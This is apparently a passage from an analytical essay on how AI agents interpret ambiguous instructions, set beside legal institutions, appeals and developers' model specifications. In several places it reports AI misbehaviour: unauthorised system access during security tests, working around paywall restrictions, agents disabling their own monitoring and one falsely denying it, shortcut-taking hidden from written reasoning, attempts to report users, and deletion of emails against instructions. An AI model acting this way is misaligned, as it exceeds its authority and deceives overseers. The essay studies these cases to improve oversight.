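Applying one reading to every case avoids arbitrary differences, but it treats cases alike only in the respects that the reading takes into account. Robodebt gave the same result to a student who earned A$13,000 evenly over a year and one who earned it all in six months. The Act distinguished between them because only the second had fortnights with no income, a difference the software consistently ignored.

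Uniform mistakes are easier to correct. Once the government gave up averaging, it could identify the people whose debts depended on it and refund them as a group. If thousands of officials had each misread the Act in their own way, someone would have had to reopen every file. A uniform mistake is also easier to recognise from complaints, provided somebody compares them.

### Logs and the time to detection

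An AI agent can keep a record of every step, which few human contractors do. One could argue that a developer can use these logs to find errors without waiting for a complaint, so the time before an error is found (d) should be short.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports this only in part. It concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so one kind of mistake led to several incidents.

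Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that should have been included. The fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August, about seven months later, when staff were collecting material for an outside evaluator. At the illustrative rate of 1,000 wrong acts a day, that delay would mean about 210,000 wrong acts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious.

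Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. Working around a restriction looks more like disobedience than misreading, but a delay in noticing the behaviour matters in the same way for both.

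Random checks are a slow way to find rare mistakes. If one instruction in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random transcripts has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one error. She would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. She would also have to recognise the error, and in the case of the lost archive, the log would probably record a successful cancellation and a saving of $15 a month.

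Logs are much more useful once someone knows what to look for. After the first owner complains, the developer can search for every account its agents closed that still held files. It can then warn the other owners, some of whom may still be able to recover their files. Buyl and colleagues would continuously measure how models use their discretion, so that a developer doesn't have to depend on complaints. Those measurements could show that agents had begun to close more accounts, though someone would still have to find out whether the owners wanted them closed.

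### Staged release

Testing a new interpretation on a small share of agents can reveal cases nobody foresaw, and it also limits the number of wrong acts if the interpretation is mistaken. If an interpretation would cause 1,000 wrong acts a day across all agents, using it in 1% of them for a week would cause about 70 wrong acts instead of 7,000.

Trials help only if someone checks the results. The government piloted Robodebt in 2015 and gave it a limited release to about 1,000 people in July 2016. Only about 40% of recipients in the pilots made contact, a strong sign that the software would end up averaging most people's income. The government launched the full system that September without properly evaluating the pilots.

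Even a developer that evaluates its trials may miss losses that take months to appear. An owner who needs the archive once a year won't complain in the first week. The developer could ask owners in the trial to check each closed account, or keep the data until they have. It could also pause the agents after a fixed number of closures under the new reading until a person has reviewed a sample, which would limit the losses even if no owner complained.

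Testing a new reading on a few agents first has a drawback when the reading is a correction. If 1% of agents get it for a week, the other 99% keep making the old mistake, about 6,900 times in the example. But sending it to all agents at once risks replacing one shared error with another. The developer can prevent most of these mistakes by telling all its agents to stop closing accounts that hold files while it tests the correction, though owners would then pay for some services a week longer than necessary.

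## Principals who cannot contest a reading

Testing a new reading on a few agents works best if owners complain when something goes wrong. A complaint is useful only if the owner can *contest* the reading, meaning challenge it before someone with the power to change it. Premise 6 of the objection is that an AI agent's principals may be unable to do this. Many principals can't, but neither can many people who deal with insurers and government offices.

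### What it takes to contest a reading

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for decisions that rely on AI. Can the person affected see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense? The test works well for a refused loan, because the applicant at least knows about the refusal. A principal may not know that her agent had anything to decide, so a test for readings has to start earlier. She can contest a reading only if

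1. she knows that the agent chose between readings,
2. she knows why it chose this one,
3. she has someone to appeal to,
4. she can afford to appeal, and
5. she can do it in time.

The owner in the subscriptions example does not meet the first condition if the agent reports "9 unused subscriptions cancelled, $140 a month saved". She cannot tell from that message that "unused" had two possible meanings. Even if the agent lists the document store by name, she may mistake it for a trial account she remembers opening.

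Even if she spots the store in the list, she can object only to that cancellation unless she also knows about the 90-day test, which may close the photo library next month. Knowing the reason also lets people adapt to a bad decision without challenging it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person trusts that the decision was correct and follows advice on how to get a better one. An owner who logs in to every service once a quarter so that the agent won't cancel it is using recourse, while one who tells the agent that log-ins are the wrong test is contesting its reading.

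Before the cancellation, the principal doesn't need a judge, because she is the authority on what she meant. Once the vendor has erased the files, she needs someone who can restore them or pay for them, and the agent can do neither. The developer's support desk may be another copy of the same model, which may also find the 90-day test sensible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that private companies set up a structurally separate appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

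An owner will not sue over a $15-a-month service, and checking the agent's readings takes up her time. If the agent reports 40 readings a day and she takes two minutes to check each one, she spends 80 minutes a day supervising software that she bought to save time.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. This vendor erases files when an account closes, so the owner can contest the agent's reading only after the agent settles on it and before it closes the account. That may be a few seconds, while the auditor asks for the records months later.

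An owner can contest a reading only if all five conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, an owner with a good objection can make it in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Making one condition certain raises the figure to about 41%. If one condition never holds, improving the other four achieves nothing, so a developer should find the weakest one before writing longer explanations.

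### Not noticing, not being able to judge, and having no channel

The subscriptions owner is the easiest principal to help. She would have known at once that the reading was wrong if she had noticed it, so a clearer message would probably have saved her records.

A clearer message helps a principal much less if they can't judge the matter. A 13-year-old tells a study agent to "help me get through the history essay". The agent writes the essay, and the child is delighted. A man with dementia tells his agent to "keep up my usual donations". The agent treats any payment he has made three times as usual, including those to a telephone fraudster, and he approves the list when the agent shows it to him.

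A layperson with no impairment can be just as unable to contest an agent's reading when the work requires expertise. Suppose she tells an agent to claim every tax deduction she is entitled to, and it treats her spare bedroom as an office. She can read every line of the return and still not know whether the deduction is lawful.

An expert is much better able to contest an agent's reading. *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026) gives the example of Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who uses Claude in his work on company acquisitions. The night before one deal closed, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Claude found that two of the exceptions they wanted contradicted representations they had already confirmed. Shapiro could check that against the documents, and he reviews the agent's drafts himself. A client using the same agent without him would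 have received the same analysis but had little chance of telling whether the contradiction was real.

Other principals notice and understand the mistake but have nobody to tell. A traveller asks a travel company's agent to get her home "as soon as possible", and it books a 4 a.m. flight with two changes. The chat closes when the agent issues the ticket, and the confirmation comes from an address that accepts no replies. She needs a way to reach someone, and a better explanation of the booking would not help her.

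### How often patients appeal

These failures count against AI agents only to the extent that human institutions do better. American health insurance is a useful comparison because insurers routinely interpret policies and coverage rules, and patients have formal rights of appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed official figures for two kinds of insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. The last row of the table multiplies the two rows above it.

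| | Marketplace plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Payment for care already given | Approval for care in advance |
| Refusals | About 85 million (in-network) | 4.1 million (full or partial) |
| Share that patients appealed | About 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 34% | 80.7% (in full or in part) |
| Share of all refusals reversed on appeal | About 0.1% | About 9% |

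Many patients don't meet the early conditions for contesting a refusal. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Reasons are also scarce. When marketplace insurers reported to the government why they had refused in-network claims, the most common category was "other", at 36%. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence they could use to challenge a decision. Marketplace patients took only about 4% of their failed appeals to outside review.

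The figures don't show that most refusals were wrong. People probably appeal their strongest cases, much as litigants choose which disputes to take to trial, and KFF notes that some of the reversed refusals may have lacked paperwork at first. The marketplace count also leaves out refused claims that insurers paid after resubmission, so some mistakes get fixed without an appeal.

Even so, many errors could go uncorrected. Patients left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals unchallenged. If one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as insurers reversed on appeal.

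The two columns also show that patients appealed far more often when they were still waiting for treatment than when they were disputing a bill. The two schemes differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to timing alone, but people may well contest a decision more often while it can still change what happens to them.

Anyone comparing AI agents with legal institutions should therefore use the institutions people actually deal with. Kolt and colleagues write that legal rules are ideally the product of transparent and publicly accountable processes, and contrast these with the private companies that now shape AI. The contrast is real, but the word "ideally" means that it compares law at its best with AI as it is. If a human contractor had lost the owner's records, the owner would most likely have complained, received an apology and perhaps a discount, and never gone to court. Most patients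 whose insurers refuse coverage never appeal either.

That is a low standard, and it doesn't excuse the agent. But it makes "the principal can't take this to court" a weaker criticism than it sounds. A better criticism would identify which condition the agent fails and show that a human in the same job would have met it.

### Whether an agent's reasons can be trusted

American law treats the reasons for a government decision as part of the right to challenge it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to tell welfare recipients why they proposed to stop their payments, and to hear them before doing so. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), it held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on. If a person defeats those grounds in court, the agency can't defend the order there with new ones.

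A principal doesn't need a full account of how the model works to contest its reading. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assumes that the person challenging a decision is a layperson, and it does not require information about the model's internal logic. One alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the result. For example, an agent might say, "I would have kept the document store if anyone had logged in since August." The store's owner needs no technical knowledge to see what is wrong with that reasoning.

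The explanation helps her only if it is true. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but models often leave out what influenced them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it in only 1–20% of cases. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that the reasoning of 12 openly available models was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did, which suggests that developers can make reasoning more faithful.

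They can also make it worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without properly doing the task. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

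If the 26% means a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, because the mentioned shortcuts fell from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any product, and taking a shortcut is different from misreading an instruction. But a developer that rewarded agents for explanations owners liked could easily get the same effect, with more agreeable explanations and no better readings.

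A model's reasoning can mislead even when the model hides nothing. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models on a task that required them to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of the classified reasoning from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often departed from the source without saying so. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to anyone who doesn't know what the task was. A principal has an advantage over an outside monitor because she wrote the instruction and can see that the agent has replaced it with another.

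In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given, and that one agent then falsely denied what it had done (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Newer models may cheat less, but they may also leave people less of their reasoning to read. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That leaves fewer shortcuts to conceal but doesn't make the models' explanations more truthful. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If agents do more of their work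 this way, their written reasoning will explain less of what they do.

A developer can check an agent's stated reason without trusting the agent by running it again on a copy of the task with one fact changed, such as adding a record of a log-in to the document store last week. If the agent still closes the store, the lack of log-ins was not its real reason, or not the only one. The owner can't easily run this test, but a developer or an outside auditor could run it with little effort for the readings that lead to complaints. An agent's stated reason is enough to start a challenge, but someone other than the agent should confirm it before relying on it to settle one.

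### Correcting an agent in a sentence

Defenders of AI agents can reply that a principal hardly needs a formal appeal, because she can type "keep anything that stores files" and the agent will follow the correction. She doesn't have to pay a lawyer or wait for a hearing, and the agent, unlike a contractor, has no reputation to defend. A working agent therefore does better than a court on the third and fourth conditions.

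The reply doesn't address the first condition, because a principal can't correct a reading she hasn't noticed. It also doesn't help once the files are gone. It works best for the principal who was already in the least danger, one who is paying attention to a task she understands.

An agent that readily accepts correction can harm a principal who can't judge its work. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind benchmark that gave agents plausible but wrong suggestions from a user. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of the tasks without the suggestions and 36.0% with them. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

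The wrong suggestions concerned how to do the task. A principal has the last word on what she wants, but she can be mistaken about how things work. An agent should accept "keep the archive" as final, but it should check the vendor's page before relying on "don't worry, closing the account won't delete anything." The taxpayer who insists that her spare bedroom counts as an office is making a claim about tax law, and the agent shouldn't file the return on her word alone.

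### Announcing a reading before acting on it

An agent can also announce its reading in advance, as the officials in *Goldberg* had to. Before cancelling anything, it might write: "I'm treating services with no log-in for 90 days as unused. That covers nine. One of them, the document store, holds files that the vendor will delete. Should I keep it?" The owner then knows that the agent made a choice and what test it used, and has time to object. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted their principals overstepped less often.

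An announcement also partly avoids the problem of unreliable reasons. Once the agent has stated the 90-day test, the owner can reject it and anyone can check whether the nine services fit it, so it doesn't matter much whether the test actually led the agent to its list.

If an agent announces only the readings it doubts, it will stay silent when it is confidently wrong. It should therefore announce its reading before any step that nobody can undo, the same rule that applies to its questions. It can put the remaining readings in one weekly list, with the most consequential first, which keeps the owner's review time well below 80 minutes a day.

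The agent also has to decide what silence means. Smith, the lender's agent in Colorado, benefited from his principal's silence, but a lending company could be expected to read its post. An owner on holiday for a week hasn't agreed to anything, so the agent should leave the document store open until she answers. Even an answer is not enough from the man with dementia, since he will approve the fraudster again.

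### Guardians and trustees

The law has long protected people who can't supervise those acting for them. A court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for a child or for an adult who lacks capacity. American guardians who manage property generally must list it at the start, file regular accounts and get the court's permission for some major steps, such as selling a house. A trustee must be loyal to the beneficiaries and keep accounts for them. Someone else can usually sue on a child's behalf, and the time limit for suing often doesn't start until the child becomes an adult.

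On paper, these rules meet all five conditions by having another person meet them on the child's behalf. The judge reads the accounts that the child can't read, and the estate generally pays for the process. Advance permission and the longer time limits deal with lateness.

These safeguards are less effective in practice. The US Government Accountability Office examined 20 closed cases in 2010 and found that guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 incapacitated people. It chose those cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common abuse is, but they show that courts supervising guardians can miss a great deal of it.

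The larger gap is that an AI agent can act for a vulnerable person even if nobody has appointed a guardian. The man with dementia may have set up his donations agent years earlier, when he was well. The software keeps paying after he loses capacity, and his family may not know it exists. At common law, a human agent's authority traditionally ended when the principal lost capacity, so people who want it to continue sign a durable power of attorney naming the person they trust.

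A developer could copy the useful part of guardianship by asking each principal, at the start, to name someone who will receive certain notices. The man's daughter might have to approve any new recipient of more than $100. But he may not want her to read about everything he buys, and an adult who is slow with technology still has the right to make foolish purchases. The agent should therefore show her the new recipient and the amount, and leave his other spending private.

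For the 13-year-old, the second person is a parent or a teacher, who can say whether "help" includes writing the essay. The taxpayer needs an accountant. If the agent tells her that only the spare bedroom claim depends on a disputed reading of the rules, she can pay the accountant to answer that question without redoing the return.

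## Which doctrines keep their reasons when moved

According to premise 7 of the objection, the reasons for many doctrines depend on the institutions around courts. This is true of the rule that protected Smith, the lender's agent in Colorado, but not of the rule that an agent should give a word the meaning it knows its principal intends. How widely the premise holds depends on the reasons for each doctrine.

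### A three-question test

Before building a doctrine into an agent, a developer can ask:

1. What is the reason for the doctrine?
2. Does that reason depend on a court, an opponent, a drafter's incentives or the separation of powers?
3. If it does, does anything in the agent's setting do the same work?

If the answer to the second question is no, the doctrine can be moved unchanged. If it is yes, whether the doctrine can be moved with a substitute or should not be moved depends on the answer to the third.

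Many doctrines have several reasons behind them, and the developer has to test whether each one holds for an agent. Lawyers disagree, for example, about why courts may refuse to apply a statute that would produce an absurd result. Some treat the refusal as a guess about what the legislature meant, and others as a power to correct the legislature's mistakes. An agent can guess what the writer of its instructions meant, but nobody has given it the power to correct the writer's mistakes.

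A doctrine can pass the test and still be a bad idea. The presumption that no word is redundant doesn't depend on anything specific to courts, but people often use redundant words. For example, an owner who asks for "a full and complete list" means the same thing by "full" and "complete".

### Eight doctrines sorted by their reasons

Some doctrines help readers infer what an author meant from how people use language. Others determine who bears the loss when a text is unclear, protect people's right to fair notice of a rule, or divide power between institutions. The table applies the test to eight doctrines.

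| Doctrine | What it mainly does | Does its reason depend on a legal institution? | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a general word by its specific neighbours | Infers meaning | No | Keep |
| Reading the text as a whole | Infers meaning | No, but it assumes a single author | Keep for each author's own text |
| Refusing absurd results | Infers meaning | Partly | Keep, but ask instead of rewriting |
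| Excluding evidence outside the document | Divides power and protects readers | Mostly | Drop, unless other people rely on the text |
| Reading against the drafter | Allocates loss | Yes | Drop for the principal's own words |
| Leniency in criminal law | Protects fair notice | Partly | Keep when the agent penalises someone |
| Avoiding constitutional doubt | Divides power | Mostly | Keep only the presumption that the principal means to act lawfully |
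| Following precedent | Divides power and protects fair notice | Partly | Treat as evidence, or as a rule when many people depend on it |

Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy "pens, paper, folders and anything else the office needs". Her list suggests small things that run out, so the agent shouldn't buy a desk, even if the office needs one. She would expect a human assistant to draw the same conclusion, without either of them thinking about how a judge would read the list.

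Reading a text as a whole works well for a single email, because one person wrote it and meant the parts to fit together. But an agent often works from a developer's guidance, a company's settings and months of messages from its owner. If the settings require two quotes for every purchase and the owner writes "just get it today", trying to reconcile them may produce a reading that nobody intended. Legal systems deal with such conflicts by ranking the authors. He and colleagues cite the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. An agent needs a ranking too, and among the owner's messages, the latest should normally take priority.

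Under another canon that He and colleagues discuss, if a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at once, neither takes effect. They suggest that developers who collect rules from the public treat contradictory rules similarly. One such exercise, with about 1,000 American adults, included a proposal that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer can set such a pair aside before training, but an agent with two contradictory sentences from its owner should ask her which one she meant.

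The absurdity doctrine lets courts depart from a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Judges reserve it for extreme cases because they would otherwise be rewriting laws that elected legislators passed. An agent can stop to ask about much less extreme results, because asking doesn't change the instruction. In 2025 an OpenAI agent bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, without checking first. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that just after an outbreak of bird flu, an agent would have to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. The price may not have been absurd in the legal sense, but it was odd enough to justify asking.

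### Loss, notice and power

The rule that ambiguous text should be read against its drafter loses its reason when applied to AI agents, because it would penalize the owner for her own vague message without benefiting anyone (see the discussion of remedies).

Lenity, the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, seems relevant to an agent only when it enforces rules. Suppose a club secretary tells an agent to "remove members who spam the group", and a member posts two links to her own bake sale. She has had no warning that this counts as spam. People should know what a rule forbids before they are punished under it, even outside court, so the agent should read "spam" narrowly and warn her first. Lenity also rests on the separation of powers, which has a rough equivalent here because the secretary should decide whom the club expels.

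A related doctrine allows US courts to strike down a law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. He and colleagues would like developers to apply it to rules such as an instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response. A model faces no punishment, so it has no claim to fair warning, but users still suffer if it applies a vague rule arbitrarily. He and colleagues mention a report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for behaviour it judged egregiously immoral, without explicit instructions from Anthropic to do so. They suspect that vague principles might encourage such behaviour but admit that the causal link is hard to show.

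Courts interpret statutes to avoid constitutional doubts partly so that they don't have to strike them down. This reason doesn't apply to agents, which don't strike down laws. Courts also do it because legislators presumably meant to stay within the constitution, and a similar reason applies to agents. An owner presumably means to stay within the law, so if she writes "email everyone who has ever bought from us", the agent should leave out customers who have unsubscribed. But it should need more than a slight doubt to narrow an instruction, because an agent that narrowed every instruction with a possible legal problem would get very little done.

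Following precedent helps people plan and treats like cases alike. A single principal needs neither from her own agent, because she can change her mind. But suppose the agent approves expense claims for sixty employees. If it paid for one person's taxi after a late shift, others will expect the same, and it should follow its earlier decision until a manager changes the policy. This requires a record that the staff can read, perhaps something like the case repositories researchers have begun to build, but it doesn't require a court.

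### Instructions that other people rely on

The rule against outside evidence is harder to judge. It makes trials cheaper and keeps out testimony that people have shaped to help them win. Neither reason matters much when the owner is available and has nothing to gain by misremembering. But the rule also protects people who rely on a document without having heard the conversations behind it. Suppose a bank buys a loan contract from the original lender. If the borrower could later reduce the interest by describing an old phone call with that lender, the bank would be owed less than the contract stated.

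An agent therefore needs to know whether anyone else acts on the words of its instruction. Usually nobody does. For example, only the agent reads "Cancel the subscriptions we no longer use," so it should use every email that helps explain the instruction.

A shop's returns policy is different. Suppose a shoe shop tells its agent to accept returns within 30 days and publishes the same sentence on its website. The owner later mentions to the agent that she meant only unworn shoes. A customer who read the website before buying a pair has worn them twice and wants to return them. The owner's remark is excellent evidence of what she meant, but the customer never saw it. The agent should honour the published sentence, or at least ask the owner before refusing the customer, and it should suggest that she change the website.

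Suppliers are in a similar position. An owner may give a supplier a signed note authorizing the agent to order up to $5,000 of stock a month, but privately tell the agent to stay under $2,000. The agent must obey the lower limit, but if it orders $3,000 of stock by mistake, the supplier can still reasonably rely on the note. Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* why agency law protects such outsiders. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the others, nobody could safely deal with an agent.

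These examples suggest a limit on the use of outside evidence. An agent can freely use private context to work out what its owner wants, but it shouldn't use that context to take away something a third party was counting on.

A second AI agent may also have only the text. If the first agent passes on "renew the software licences" without the email excluding the design team's, the second will renew them all. But the second agent doesn't rely on the words as the customer or the supplier does. It needs the email, which the first agent should pass on.

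### Marmor: strategic and cooperative speech

Doctrines that infer meaning may work better for an agent than for a court. The philosopher of law Andrei Marmor argues in *The Language of Law* (2014) that legislation is partly strategic speech. He builds on Paul Grice's account of ordinary conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and so is being relevant and sufficiently informative. This lets them infer more than the words literally mean. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, the driver can infer that the garage is probably open.

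Legislators are often less cooperative. Some may vote for a vague word hoping that courts will read it broadly, while their opponents vote for it hoping for a narrow reading. He et al. likewise observe that ambiguous drafting helps build consensus, because each side can keep the meaning it prefers. A judge therefore can't infer much from a statute's silence. The legislators may have left a case out because they decided to exclude it, or because they couldn't agree.

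The business owner, by contrast, wants her agent to understand her. If she writes "keep the payroll and design software", the agent has fairly good reason to think she was worried about losing those services. Her silence about the document store is only weak evidence that she was willing to lose it, because even cooperative people forget things.

Some instructions are deliberately vague too. Two business partners who disagree about cash flow might compromise by telling their agent to "pay suppliers promptly", which one takes to mean within a week and the other by the due date. An agent that asks only one of them what it means will get that partner's side of the argument, so it should ask both. A manager might tell an agent to "deal with the complaints discreetly" because he doesn't want a record of having told it to delete them. The agent should ask him to say plainly what he wants, since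 guessing would help him avoid that record.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already provide some substitutes for legal institutions, including long public documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for its Claude models, and the company aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it. When announcing the document, Anthropic said that its guidelines on specific subjects, such as medical advice, should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Claude can therefore give the constitution priority if other guidance conflicts with it.

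The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any rule Anthropic might write, and to act well where a rule fails to anticipate the facts. This is close to the situation sense Llewellyn admired in judges. Where the document is unclear, Claude should prefer the reading that makes it most coherent, in light of the text and Anthropic's explanations. Claude should read a user's request neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification if the request is genuinely ambiguous.

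Anthropic also tries to explain the rules it does set. These explanations partly fill a gap that He et al. found in the original version of Constitutional AI, which had no equivalent of the records legislatures leave to help later readers. An owner's one-line message usually comes with no explanation.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" as their actions become more consequential. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should now follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what its author wants. If the request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every plausible reading. It should check with users who might not endorse their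 request on reflection and, where necessary, seek clarification or offer a safer alternative.

OpenAI is trying to avoid both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and acts on its guess. A model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has already made.

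An AI agent can sometimes satisfy several readings of an instruction at once, an option judges seldom have. In the subscriptions case, exporting the files before cancelling the account would satisfy both readings of "use".

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec also has a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. This is nearly the opposite of a rule against outside evidence, but Mowshowitz reports that a model should not overgeneralise from context or let it override the details of a request. For example, an owner who usually books cheap hotels may still want the expensive one she has just named.

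OpenAI uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between instructions from different authors. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model gives priority to the letter and spirit of the higher-level one. Root-level rules have the highest authority and come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules.

In October OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. An owner who is tired of questions can now tell the agent to stop worrying about side effects, and may lose the warning that would have saved her archive. OpenAI did add a root-level rule that a model should treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why this rule covers only side effects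 rather than all effects. A rule like this could help in cases like Anthropic's security tests, where Claude was told it was in a simulation but was working on the real internet. But that false assurance might itself have counted as an instruction that overrides the rule.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Court records overrepresent difficult cases, because trials tend to come from close disputes. An agent that learned only from OpenAI's examples might handle obvious requests well but have little guidance on what "use" means.

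Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the guidance. KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap, and says that OpenAI revises the Spec in response to public feedback and new cases that need a rule. This process works a little like an appeal court, since one bad answer can lead to a clearer rule for everyone. But OpenAI writes the rules, the tests and the revisions, and although an owner who has lost her records can send feedback, nobody has to rule on her complaint.

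### Desai and Riedl: limits that don't depend on the agent

Written guidance works only if the model follows it. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, are more interested in limits that apply even if the model ignores the guidance. In their 2025 paper, a principal tells a human agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100, and the agent spends $150. If that exceeds his authority, he has to pay the extra $50 himself, a penalty that doesn't work on software.

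In their later article, Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to do both. Their main example is the application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program asks another for information or action. The second program checks the request and can refuse it.

They imagine Marla, a historian who asks her agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. The seller's system requests payment from Marla's card company, which declines because the price is above her credit limit. For smaller purchases, Marla could ask her bank to alert her whenever a transaction exceeds $250, and cancel any she doesn't want. She could also dispute a payment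 later and ask for a chargeback, which reverses it.

These controls serve some of agency law's purposes better than the law does. The credit limit prevents the loss, while a court could only decide afterwards who should bear it. The limit also works even though the agent has mistaken Marla's silence about price for permission to pay anything. Desai and Riedl add that AI companies have a commercial reason to reduce such errors, because sellers can refuse orders from an agent that causes too many returns and chargebacks.

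But a computer at the other end can catch a misreading only if the misreading affects something the computer checks, such as the price or the customer's identity. In the subscriptions case, the vendor receives a properly formatted request from the right account, with no payment to block or reverse. Desai and Riedl cite a similar loss involving OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. It ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving and deleted her emails. That sounds more like forgetting or disobeying than misreading, but the email system still carried out the deletions.

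To catch mistakes that such checks miss, Desai and Riedl want agents to explain what they understand before they do anything irreversible, much like the announcements discussed earlier. They distinguish asking for clarification when the user gives the instruction from asking for confirmation just before acting. The subscriptions agent could do both, asking at the start what "use" means and asking for confirmation at the last step, when it might first learn that the vendor erases files. Confirming everything would frustrate users, and Desai and Riedl leave the right balance to future research.

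### Which institutions still have no substitute

The next table compares these measures with the five features of legal reading in the objection.

| Feature of legal reading | Partial substitutes in use | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral judge who hears both sides | Questions to the principal, and developers' tests of their own models | An independent person who can hear a complaint and change the reading |
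| Remedies | Spending limits, alerts and chargebacks | Repair for deleted files and other losses that involve no payment |
| Precedent | Written guidance with examples, which developers revise | Reasoned decisions on difficult cases |
| Shared professional culture | Training in judgment, with explanations of the rules | Criticism from colleagues and opponents who know the principal's work |
| Time for second thoughts | Confirmations and explanations before acting | A dependable pause when the principal doesn't answer |

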